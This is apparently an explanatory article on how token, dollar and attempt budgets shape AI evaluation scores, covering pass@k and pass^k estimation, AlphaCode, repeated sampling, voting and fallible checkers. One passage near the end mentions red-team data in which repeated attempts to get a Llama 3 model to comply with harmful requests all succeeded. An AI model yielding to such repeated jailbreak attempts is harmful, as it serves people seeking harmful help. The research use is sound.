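# Tokens, dollars and attempts as measures of how hard an AI model was tested

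## What is counted when a model is tested

In an evaluation, an AI model works on a task and a checker, such as a set of unit tests, a proof checker or a second model, decides whether the result is right. A benchmark is a fixed collection of such tasks, and a model's score on it is usually the share of tasks it solves. Early language models mostly answered each question in one go, so testers could report little beyond that share. Current models can work on a single task for hours, running programs and correcting their own mistakes, and their scores depend on how much of this work the tester allows. Testers set this limit in attempts, tokens (the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes), steps, hours or dollars. Researchers call the computation a trained model uses while working on a task inference compute, or test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation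 used in training.

### Why a failure is ambiguous

Elicitation means getting a model to show in a test what it can do. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, lists several methods in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, including prompts that encourage a model to break a task into parts, access to tools such as a command line, and generating several candidate answers before choosing one. Methods like these can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, according to research that AISI cites. A tester who leaves them out may therefore judge a model harmless when a skilled user could get much more from it.

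Elicitation also includes giving the model a large enough budget. A model that fails a task may lack the ability or may have run out of budget, and the score alone doesn't show which. AISI's test The Last Ones is a long simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model the institute tested could finish it on less than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could finish with more tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares tight budgets to examining a human expert under severe time pressure.

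Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that when a strong model fails a task on every one of many tries, the task is most often broken, so this explanation also has to be ruled out.

### One run, from prompt to score

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces a run in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. The task comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, each with its code and a set of tests.

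A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To make it an agent, which can act and respond to the results, engineers wrap it in a scaffold, or harness, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools and calls it repeatedly. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the equation agent = model + harness, so a test of an agent is always a test of both.

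The scaffold first assembles a prompt from its instructions, a description of the tools and the bug report. The model reads this prompt as input tokens and writes output tokens, which in the first round of the Astropy run were mostly a plan. Later outputs specified actions. In round 10 the agent opened a test file and wrote a small program to reproduce the bug, and in round 23 it ran tests. It finished in round 31 with a summary of its fix. The checker then runs the benchmark's tests on the changed code, and the run counts as solved or unsolved.

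*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the scaffold works in OpenAI's coding agent. When the model issues a command, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the end of the previous prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. Every call therefore includes the history again, which greatly affects token counts.

Suppose an agent's first prompt has 5,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, half written by the model and half returned by a tool. On the thirtieth call the prompt is only 34,000 tokens long, but the model has read 585,000 tokens over the thirty calls. With sixty steps, the total would be about 2.1 million. Most of an agent's token count comes from rereading the same text.

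Providers reduce the cost of the repeated part by caching, or storing the work already done on it. *Agentic-imodels*, a 2026 paper on automated research, puts the price of cached tokens at about a tenth of the price of fresh input, so it lists the two in separate columns. Bai and colleagues found that, even with a discount, re-reading was the largest part of Sonnet 4.5's bill in every phase of the work.

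Many models also write reasoning tokens, which are their thinking before an answer or between tool calls. *Reasoning models* explains that developers cannot see these tokens through OpenAI's API, but the tokens still take up space in the context window and OpenAI charges for them.

Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that it can handle in one call. A long run would soon fill it, so scaffolds use compaction, replacing the older part of the history with a summary when the history nears the limit. McFadyen and colleagues set theirs to do this at 130,000 tokens, which let them give models with windows as small as 200,000 tokens a total allowance of up to 30 million. AISI's testing software, Inspect, starts compaction at 90% of the window by default, according to *Compaction*, part of its manual. The full history stays in the record, but the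 model continues from the summary and loses anything the summary left out, unless the agent saved it to a file or looks it up again.

An attempt is the whole sequence from first prompt to final result. It is also called a trial, sample, run or trajectory. Testers usually make several attempts because a model's results vary from one to the next.

### The units

| Unit | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Attempts | Independent tries at a task, each from a fresh start |
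| Tokens | Pieces of text the model reads and writes |
| Steps | Exchanges between the agent and its environment, each beginning with one call to the model |
| Hours | Time the run takes, with or without waiting |
| Dollars | Tokens of each kind, multiplied by the provider's price for that kind |

Each of these needs a further definition before two testers can be sure they mean the same thing. For example, AISI's *Setting Limits*, another part of the Inspect manual, describes a token limit that counts everything by default, but a tester can have it count only output, or a weighted mix such as all the output plus a tenth of the input. Depending on the rule, the invented thirty-step run above comes to 600,000, 15,000 or 73,500 tokens.

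Time is also measured inconsistently. One of Inspect's clocks runs continuously, while another excludes time spent waiting, for instance when a provider is too busy to answer. Steps are even less consistent, because many people call them turns and disagree about what a turn is. AISI counts each call to the model as a turn, while Bolin counts everything from the user's message to the agent's final reply, which may include hundreds of tool calls. A limit of 100 turns can therefore allow much more work under Bolin's definition than under AISI's.

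### Budget and spend

The budget is the most a model may use on a task. The spend is the amount it actually uses, which can be far lower.

When a run reaches its limit in Inspect, the software stops it and scores whatever is there, which AISI says is nearly always marked incorrect. But many failed runs end before reaching the limit. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly and, in one version of their experiment, told them each time whether they were right. A run ended when the model answered correctly, when it used up its tokens, or when a second model judged that it was submitting essentially the same answer over and over. Solve rates were similar on two of their benchmarks, at 69% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of software engineering tasks, and 66% on TerminalBench, where the agent works at a command line. But only about 1% of the failed runs on SWE-Bench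 Pro had used up their budget of 30 million tokens, compared with 39% on TerminalBench, where the budget was 10 million.

So a larger token budget alone would have made almost no difference to the SWE-Bench Pro failures, because those agents had stopped finding new things to try. For many of the TerminalBench failures, it is unclear whether more tokens would have helped. A reader who knew only the two budgets might well have guessed the opposite, since SWE-Bench Pro had the larger one.

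Spending also varies by chance. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of 500 problems. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases runs on the same problem differed thirtyfold. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off.

Nobody raised a limit here, so I don't think the data show that extra tokens are useless.

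In the study, runs that happened to spend more contained far more repeated viewing and editing of the same files than runs that spent less. Agents often spent more because they were stuck. It would take a separate experiment to find out whether a stuck agent would recover if it could go on for longer.

### One long attempt or several short ones

A budget of 10 million tokens can go into a single attempt (serial spending) or into ten attempts of 1 million each (parallel spending).

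Serial spending, on one long attempt, suits tasks whose later steps depend on earlier ones. If a task takes 3 million tokens of continuous effort, ten attempts of 1 million tokens each will all fail. Parallel spending, on many shorter attempts, suits tasks where a short attempt can succeed but often goes wrong early. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is 89%. Testers call this probability pass@10, or pass@k for k attempts. Using the successful attempt requires some way to tell which one it was.

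McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones using the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, dividing 5 million tokens among ten attempts raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems, dividing 10 million tokens the same way raised the average only from 62.5% to 65%, and three of the newer models scored lower than they did with one long attempt. The FrontierMath results cover only twelve problems, so the small difference there is weak evidence.

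### Reading a score-versus-budget curve

Since the score depends on the budget, the natural thing to report is a curve, with the budget along the bottom and the score up the side. Here are invented scores for two models:

| Tokens allowed per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 30% |
| 10 million | 35% | 38% |
| 100 million | 50% | 39% |

On an ordinary axis, the first two rows would fall in the leftmost tenth of the plot. Testers therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances multiply the budget by the same factor, so the gap from 1 to 10 million is as wide as the gap from 10 to 100 million. Model A's scores then lie on a straight line because each tenfold increase in budget adds 15 points. The first 15 points take 9 million extra tokens per task, and the next 15 take 90 million.

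A tester does not need a separate experiment for every row. McFadyen and colleagues run each attempt with a large budget and note the token count at which it first reaches its final score. If attempt *i* ends with score *s*ᵢ and first reaches it after *κ*ᵢ tokens, its score at budget *t* is

*S*ᵢ(*t*) = *s*ᵢ if *κ*ᵢ ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise.

The curve is the average of these over all attempts. A task solved after 3 million tokens counts as a failure in the first row of the table and a success in the other two. A curve built this way can never fall. It is also generous, because a right answer counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. When the same researchers counted only the first or the last submission from models that had received no feedback, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks.

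Model A's score was still rising at the largest budget tested, so its 50% is a lower bound. A can solve about half the tasks, allowing for chance variation between runs, and might solve more with a larger budget. The table doesn't show how many more. The score might reach 65% at a billion tokens, or it might level off just past the tested range. Model B gained only one percentage point from its last tenfold increase in budget, so its curve has flattened, and 39% is a reasonable estimate of its ceiling under this setup. B would have ranked first if both models had been tested only at 1 million tokens.

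The qualifier "under this setup" matters because limits other than the token budget can also flatten the curve. Suppose the scaffold also stops every run after 100 steps, and B has typically used 8 million tokens by that point. Raising its token budget from 10 million to 100 million would change almost nothing, and the curve would go flat well below what B could achieve with more steps. McFadyen and colleagues warn that step caps and timeouts can both produce this kind of false plateau. Evaluators can detect one by comparing the tokens used with the budget and checking what ended the failed runs.

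## Counting attempts in HumanEval and AlphaCode

Researchers were already limiting code-writing systems to a set number of tries in 2019. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that turned pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in plain English, into C++. The system proposed many translations of each line and tried out combinations, starting with the most probable. Each trial allowed one call to the compiler and one run on a set of public tests. The researchers counted trials so that groups with faster and slower computers could compare results fairly. The system had to submit one final program, which was also run on hidden tests. With 100 trials, the best method produced a correct program for 44.7% of the test examples, compared with about 25% when the system used the most likely translation of every line.

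*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) credits Kulal's group with pass@k, but in its own version a problem counts as solved if any of the *k* attempts succeeds, so nobody has to choose a final program. The paper introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, and HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a short description of what it should do, and an average of 7.7 unit tests check the result. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because Codex's training data already contained solutions to many published ones.

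The largest Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 46.8% with ten. With 100 attempts it solved 72.3% according to the paper's results table, but 70.2% according to its abstract. Later models soon passed these scores, and their ranking sometimes depended on the number of attempts. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) collects scores in which OpenAI's code-davinci-002 beats a 13-billion-parameter Code Llama model with one attempt (47.0% to 43.3%) but loses to it with 100 (92.1% to 94.1%). The survey also notes that different papers report inconsistent HumanEval scores, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

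The best temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of each token is, depends on the number of attempts. For a mid-sized Codex, Chen and colleagues got the highest pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the highest pass@100 at 0.8. Higher temperatures make attempts more varied, which helps when only one has to succeed. A tester who tunes the temperature for single attempts and then makes 100 will probably underestimate pass@100.

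### Estimating pass@k

If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The tester doesn't know *p*, so they have to estimate pass@k. Making *k* attempts and checking whether any succeeds gives only a yes or a no for each task, and the result may change if the tester repeats the experiment.

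Chen and colleagues instead make a larger number of attempts, *n*, and count the successes, *c*. They used 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@k for values of *k* up to 100. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to pick *k* attempts out of *n*. A selection contains no success only if all *k* come from the *n* − *c* failures, and there are C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ways to do that. The share of selections with at least one success is therefore

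1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

The benchmark score is the average of this estimate over all tasks. When fewer than *k* attempts failed, every selection of *k* attempts includes a success, so the estimate is 1. When *k* is 1, the formula reduces to the success rate, *c*/*n*.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task and succeeds once, and the tester wants pass@5. Of the 252 ways to pick five of the ten attempts, 126 leave out the success, so the estimate is 0.50. The shortcut of putting the observed success rate into the first formula, 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)ᵏ, gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41. This is equivalent to putting each attempt back before picking the next, so the same failure can be picked more than once.

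One example can't show which formula is right. If the model's true success rate happens to be 10%, the true pass@5 is 0.41, and the shortcut looks better. But a tester doesn't always see one success in ten from such a model. Here is what happens over many repetitions of the experiment:

| Successes in ten attempts | How often this occurs | Estimate by counting selections | Estimate by the shortcut |
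|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 38.7% | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 19.4% | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 5.7% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 4 or more | 1.3% | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Average, weighted by frequency | | 0.41 | 0.35 |

About a third of the time the model never succeeds, and both methods give zero. The counting method's higher estimates in the other rows exactly offset these zeros. The shortcut's do not, because pass@k rises steeply at low *p* and then levels off, so underestimating *p* lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. The shortcut is therefore too low on average whenever *k* is above 1 and success is neither impossible nor certain.

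An unbiased estimate can still be noisy, and testers differ in how many attempts they make. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that the developers of StarCoder, a code model, used 200 attempts per problem for open models and 20 for models they reached through an API. Twenty attempts can give a rough estimate of pass@1 or pass@10 but no direct estimate of pass@100, because the formula requires *n* to be at least *k*. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on training several models to write code together, still uses this formula.

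### Easy tasks, hard tasks and the average

Two models with the same pass@1 can benefit differently from more attempts. Suppose both score 50%. If the first model has a 50% chance of solving each task on every attempt, its pass@10 is 99.9%. If the second always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@10 is still 50%.

If Codex had solved every HumanEval problem with the same 28.8% probability per attempt, it would have solved about 97% of them within ten attempts. The measured figure was 46.8%, because its chance of success varied widely between problems. Chen and colleagues print three problems on which that chance was 90%, 17% and 0.5% per attempt. In ten attempts, Codex would almost certainly solve the first, but it would have about an 84% chance of solving the second and a 5% chance of solving the third. Even with 100 attempts, its chance of solving the third would be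 only 39%.

The rise from pass@1 to pass@100 depends mostly on how many tasks a model solves only rarely, and readers can't work that out from pass@1 alone. If testers publish the number of attempts (*n*) and the number of correct attempts (*c*) for each task, readers can calculate pass@*k* for every *k* up to *n* and see which tasks the model never solved.

### AlphaCode's million attempts and ten submissions

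HumanEval's problems need only short functions. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) addresses programming contests, in which people write whole programs to solve unfamiliar problems. Contestants see a few example tests, but hidden tests decide the result, and contestants lose points for wrong submissions. A system that submitted thousands of programs would be exploiting the hidden tests in a way no human contestant could.

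The researchers therefore counted attempts and submissions separately. Their measure, *n*@*k*, is the share of problems that a system solves when it generates *k* programs and submits *n* of them. (In the formula above, *n* is the total number of attempts.) They usually allowed ten submissions. Pass@k is the case in which the system submits every program it generates, so no method of choosing among the same programs could score higher.

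AlphaCode generated as many as a million programs for each problem and narrowed them to ten. The model wrote half the programs in Python and half in C++, with random topic labels and difficulty ratings in the prompt to make the programs more varied. The system ran each program on the example tests in the problem statement and discarded those that failed, usually about 99% of them. For roughly one problem in ten, no program passed. For many others, thousands passed, and many of these did the same thing with different code. A second model then generated new test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave identical outputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, on the theory that correct programs tend to give the same outputs while incorrect ones fail in many different ways.

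These are the solve rates of the 41-billion-parameter model on the validation problems, with ten submissions per problem:

| Programs generated per problem | Without grouping | With grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 31.8% | 34.2% |

With grouping, the first two tenfold increases in the number of programs added 5.2 and 5.6 points to the solve rate, and the last added 2.4. Li and colleagues found that the solve rate rose roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic axis, with a slight downward bend at the top when they allowed only ten submissions. The bend did not appear when the system could submit everything, so at least part of it came from choosing the wrong ten programs while the model was still producing new correct answers. Grouping improved selection enough that 100,000 programs matched the solve rate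 of a million without it.

A metric's name can hide how many programs a model generated. Chen and colleagues had earlier tried Codex on APPS, another set of programming problems, by generating 1,000 programs for each problem and keeping those that passed three example tests. They called the success rate of one surviving program "filtered pass@1", which a reader could take to mean that the model made only one attempt. On introductory problems it was 22.8%, compared with 20.2% for 100 unfiltered attempts and 4.1% for one.

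In simulated contests on the website Codeforces, about 54% of contestants ranked above AlphaCode when it could submit at most ten programs per problem. Without that limit the figure fell to about 49%, but AlphaCode's average number of submissions per solved problem rose from 2.4 to 28.8. Contests also penalise slow answers, which a count of attempts doesn't capture, and AlphaCode's speed in generating programs depended on how many chips it had. Under the ten-submission limit, the share of contestants ahead of it could have been between 48% and 77%, depending on the time penalty.

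### Requiring every attempt to succeed

Pass@k gives a model full credit for a problem if at least one of k attempts succeeds, however many others fail. This suits a search for a proof or a security flaw, where one success may be enough. It is a poor guide to how reliably a model would do the same routine job every day.

Pass^k is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed. If each attempt has a success rate of *p*, pass^k equals *p*ᵏ. Testers can estimate it from *n* attempts, *c* of them correct, by calculating the fraction of possible selections of *k* attempts that contain only successes, which is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). If a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, its estimated pass^4 is 5/15, or one third.

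Pass^k falls as *k* grows, and it ranks the two models in the opposite order from pass@k. The model with an even chance on every task scored 99.9% on pass@10 but has a pass^10 of 0.1%, while the model that always solves half the tasks stays at 50%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) built on this idea, which it traces to Yao and colleagues (2024). Its benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when the test required consistency.

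The consistency measure, family pass^4, is stricter than ordinary pass^4. The questions come in 136 families of four, each an original question and three variations on it. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers. Ordinary pass^4 would require only four correct answers to one question. A model can fail a family by giving different answers to the same question or by reliably getting one of the variations wrong. The score doesn't distinguish between these failures, and rerunning a model that always misses the same variation would never earn it credit for the family.

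OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top scorer, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. If its errors had been independent, it would have answered all 16 questions correctly in about 70% of families. It did so in 92.4%, so its errors must have clustered in a small number of families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers, and Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less there than on text, so many of these failures would probably remain even with more thinking tokens.

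To make the test hard for models, the researchers also required that at least one of five models answer each original question wrongly, so the 85.8% is not an estimate of how consistent models are on easy questions in general. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that even a model with scores like these could fail most multi-step tasks if its errors compound. With a 97% chance of success at each step, independent errors and no chance to correct them, a model would fail most tasks of 23 or more steps.

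### Base and trained models at large k

In 2025 pass@k became central to an argument about what training does. Developers start with a base model, which has learned to predict text. Many then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and successful kinds of attempt become more likely. The trained models do much better on a single try, but Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that base models could overtake them when both had many attempts. They concluded that the trained models' lines of reasoning were already present in the base models, and that training had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

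An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving any task on each attempt. After training, it has a 90% chance on four fifths of the tasks and no chance on the rest. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 72%. But the trained model never gets above 80%, however many attempts it makes, while the base model passes that level at the 32nd attempt and reaches 99% by the hundredth.

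*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports contrary results, though not as a direct reply. Three trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters stayed clearly ahead of their base versions as the number of attempts rose, which the paper takes as a sign that training had taught them new ways of reasoning. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gap narrowed. However, the experiment stopped at 16 attempts. In the invented example, the trained model is still ahead at 16 attempts, by 80% to 56%, so a lead at that point doesn't rule out the base model overtaking it with more attempts.

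Yue and colleagues treat pass@k as a measure of a model's "reasoning boundary", but if a checker looks only at the final answer, a model with enough attempts can succeed by guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing has a pass@16 of 99%. A crossing at large *k* is better evidence when the answer is hard to guess, as with a working program, or when someone has also checked the reasoning.

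A genuine crossing shows that the base model sometimes produces correct answers that the trained model has stopped producing. This matters to a tester who wants to know what a model could do with heavy sampling, but a user who sees one answer is still much better off with the trained model. Both papers also tested models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show what reinforcement learning adds to current ones.

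### When attempts are a fair unit

Comparing two models at the same *k* is fair only if their attempts take about the same amount of computation. Different sizes of Codex don't meet this condition, because a larger model does more computation for each token. Li and colleagues compared three designs of a model with just over a billion parameters, allowing each 10,000 programs and ten submissions per problem. All three had solve rates between 17.0% and 18.5%. But the fastest design produced 4.74 programs per second on one of Google's AI chips and the slowest produced 0.37, so the slowest needed almost 13 times as much chip time for the same number of attempts.

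Even with a single model, an agent's token use can vary widely between attempts. Bai and colleagues found that repeated runs on the same coding problem sometimes differed thirtyfold. Ten attempts could be ten quick failures or ten long investigations, so testers who want to compare equal effort have to fix the total budget instead of the number of attempts.

The other condition is a checker that can identify a successful attempt. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the unit tests choose the best of *k* attempts. A programmer with a good test suite has something close to that oracle. Without one, a successful attempt is hard to tell apart from the others. A version of Codex with extra training solved 77.5% of HumanEval within 100 attempts, but only 44.5% when the researchers submitted the attempt that had the highest average probability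 per token under the model.

The checker also has to be accurate, especially as *k* grows, because each attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass. If a wrong program passes on 1% of attempts, a model that can't solve the task will still score 63% on pass@100. Li and colleagues reported a false positive rate (wrong programs that pass every test) of 30% to 60% in earlier contest datasets, and cut it to 4% in their own, partly by adding tests.

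## The 2024 repeated-sampling study and the problem of choosing an answer

AlphaCode, which generated a million programs per problem, was built for programming contests. Two years later, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated sampling with general-purpose models, on mathematics as well as code. The paper measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. On coding tasks, coverage is the same as pass@k, and the paper used the same estimator.

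Most of the models were open models from the Llama 3, Gemma and Pythia families, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. On four of the benchmarks, they made 10,000 independent attempts per problem on samples of 128 to 140 problems. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems and MATH of harder competition problems. MiniF2F-MATH requires proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and CodeContests is the set of programming problems that Li and colleagues built for AlphaCode. The fifth benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, contains 300 real software bugs. Each attempt at a bug was a full agent run, so the researchers limited the model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, to 250 attempts per bug.

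Coverage rose with more attempts in almost every case. Gemma-2B went from 0.02% on CodeContests with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000, and Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. Some of Pythia's successes on MATH were probably lucky guesses. On CodeContests, where guessing is much harder, no Pythia model solved any problems.

The result that drew the most attention was on SWE-bench Lite, where coverage by DeepSeek's model rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The comparison favors repeated sampling, because that system submitted one fix per bug, while DeepSeek's model got credit if any of its 250 fixes passed the benchmark's own tests. A programmer with a new bug doesn't have those tests. The tests were also unreliable for 34 of the bugs, giving different results for the same fix, so the researchers ran them 11 times and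 took the majority result.

These scores are now out of date. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported 78.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a different selection of problems from the same source, by choosing one run per problem. The 2024 study still matters for the shape of its curves and for its results when the researchers had to pick an answer.

### Why coverage follows a smooth curve

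Brown and colleagues found that they could often describe coverage *c* after *k* attempts with an exponentiated power law,

*c* ≈ exp(*a* *k*ᵇ),

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model and benchmark. Both are negative, and *a* is the logarithm of coverage with one attempt. A curve drawn through the two SWE-bench Lite results, for example, has *a* = −1.84 and *b* = −0.21. It puts coverage at 27% with five attempts, and the measured figure was 29.6%. The fit is looser in some other cases, especially on MiniF2F-MATH.

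The power-law fit is surprising. For a single task with success probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so each extra attempt shrinks the chance that the task is still unsolved by the same factor. This is exponential decay, which is much faster than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this exponential pattern in individual problems from the 2024 data, and found the power law only in the average across problems.

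The explanation lies in how *p* varies between tasks. Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark have a *p* of 10%, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, and so on.

| Attempts | Solved, *p* = 10% | Solved, *p* = 1% | Solved, *p* = 0.1% | Solved, all tasks | Unsolved, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 35% | 65% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 67% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 84% | 16% |
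| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 8% |

Each group goes quickly from mostly unsolved to solved, and by then the model has started solving tasks in the next group. Because each group is half the size of the one before, every tenfold increase in attempts halves the number of tasks left unsolved, which is a power law even though no single task follows one.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove the general version. For large *k*, the negative logarithm of coverage falls in proportion to *k*^(−β) if the density of tasks near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(β − 1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. The explanation is supported by an exception they found in data from researchers who repeatedly tried to get models to comply with harmful requests. Attacks on one Llama 3 model succeeded faster than any power law allows. Every request had worked within the permitted number of tries, so there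 were no nearly impossible requests to slow the average down.

The shape of a coverage curve therefore depends on the benchmark as much as on the model. Removing the hardest tasks would change it even if the model stayed the same.

### Voting and ranking

Coverage assumes that somebody can recognise the correct attempt. Brown and colleagues had automatic checkers for the Lean proofs and the code. For GSM8K and MATH they had only the answer key, which a real user wouldn't have, so they also tested ways of choosing an answer without it. In this approach, which testers call best-of-n, the model makes *n* attempts and a rule picks the one to submit.

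On MATH, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9% to 98.4%. The selection rule that improved most over the same range went from 40.5% to 41.4%. These rules stop improving at about 100 attempts according to the paper's main text, and at several hundred according to its abstract.

One of the rules was majority vote, also called self-consistency. The system extracts the final answer from each attempt and returns the most common one, even if it appears in less than half of the attempts. Suppose the correct answer appears in 30% of attempts, so coverage is close to 100% with 100 or more attempts. If the wrong answers are scattered, with none above 10%, a vote over 100 attempts will almost certainly be right. But if one wrong answer appears in 40% of attempts, the vote will be right only about 11% of the time with 100 attempts, and almost never with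 1,000.

With enough attempts, a vote settles on the model's most common answer, so its score approaches the share of problems on which that answer is correct. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) measured this with 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 MATH problems. Coverage reached 88%, while the vote's score levelled off at 45% by about 64 attempts. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so most of the vote's successes came from cases like the first one above, where errors scattered and the correct answer won without a majority.

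Voting can also make a model less accurate on a given problem. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that a vote over 64 attempts lowered small models' expected accuracy on most of the hard science problems it examined. The average score did not necessarily fall, because a drop from a 10% chance of success to zero on one problem is smaller than a rise from 60% to 100% on another.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether voting works better when models reason before answering, using two Qwen3 models whose reasoning users can switch on or off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on MATH, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. Matching errors should make voting less effective, but reasoning also left far fewer problems on which the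 vote was in doubt. Across the eight models in the study, voting over eight attempts instead of relying on one removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Althoubi also tried weighting votes by various signs of a model's confidence, but none of 280 combinations reliably beat a plain vote.

The other common approach is to rank attempts with a reward model, which developers train to score answers, and submit the one with the highest score. In principle this can find a correct answer that appears only once in 10,000 attempts, but in practice it levelled off at about the same point as voting, and so did a vote weighted by the scores. More attempts produce more correct answers, but also more wrong answers with unusually high scores. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that with enough attempts, success depends only on how often the answers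 at the very top of the scoring scale are right.

This limit comes from the scorer, and better scorers have raised it. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the written solutions that led to correct GSM8K answers and found valid reasoning in over 90%, even on problems the model rarely solved, so a good judge could have used the reasoning to help identify correct answers. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined many reward models and judge models, giving more weight to those they estimated were more accurate. Their method, Weaver, averaged 87.7% across several reasoning and mathematics tasks with attempts from Llama 3.3 70B, and beat majority vote by 13.5%. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) describes a trained verifier that reduced selection error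 on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, to 3.1%, compared with 24.7% for majority vote. That result is for 32 attempts and covers only puzzles with at least one right and one wrong attempt.

Such gains don't always carry over to other subjects. When Iyengar used Weaver's scores to choose among another Llama model's attempts, accuracy was 86% to 93% on MATH but only about 43% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. A single call to a judge model did better on GPQA, at 46% to 49%.

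Ranking matters more for agents, because two runs that edit the same program rarely end in identical text, which voting requires. Kwok and colleagues found that an ordinary judge model, asked for a whole-number score, gave both runs the same score in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench. They instead averaged 20 possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, which separates runs that would have received the same whole number. They also repeated the judgment and split it into several criteria. The runs they selected this way solved 86.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks. A perfect selector would have reached 98.9%, but that figure pools runs from every system on the leaderboard, so the two percentages may not be based on the same attempts.

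### A checker that makes mistakes

A checker accepts or rejects each attempt separately, so a system can keep trying until one passes. Lean's proof checker does not accept wrong proofs, so every gain in coverage on Lean proofs is a gain in usable results. Unit tests and judge models, however, accept some wrong answers.

Suppose 2% of a model's attempts at a task are right, and the checker accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it accepts 20 right ones and 49 wrong ones. The first attempt to pass is therefore right 20 times out of 69, or 29% of the time. More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but the chance that the first one to pass is right stays at 29%.

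| Attempts allowed | Coverage | Success if the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers | Success if it accepts 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 15% | 18% |
| 100 | 87% | 29% | 64% |
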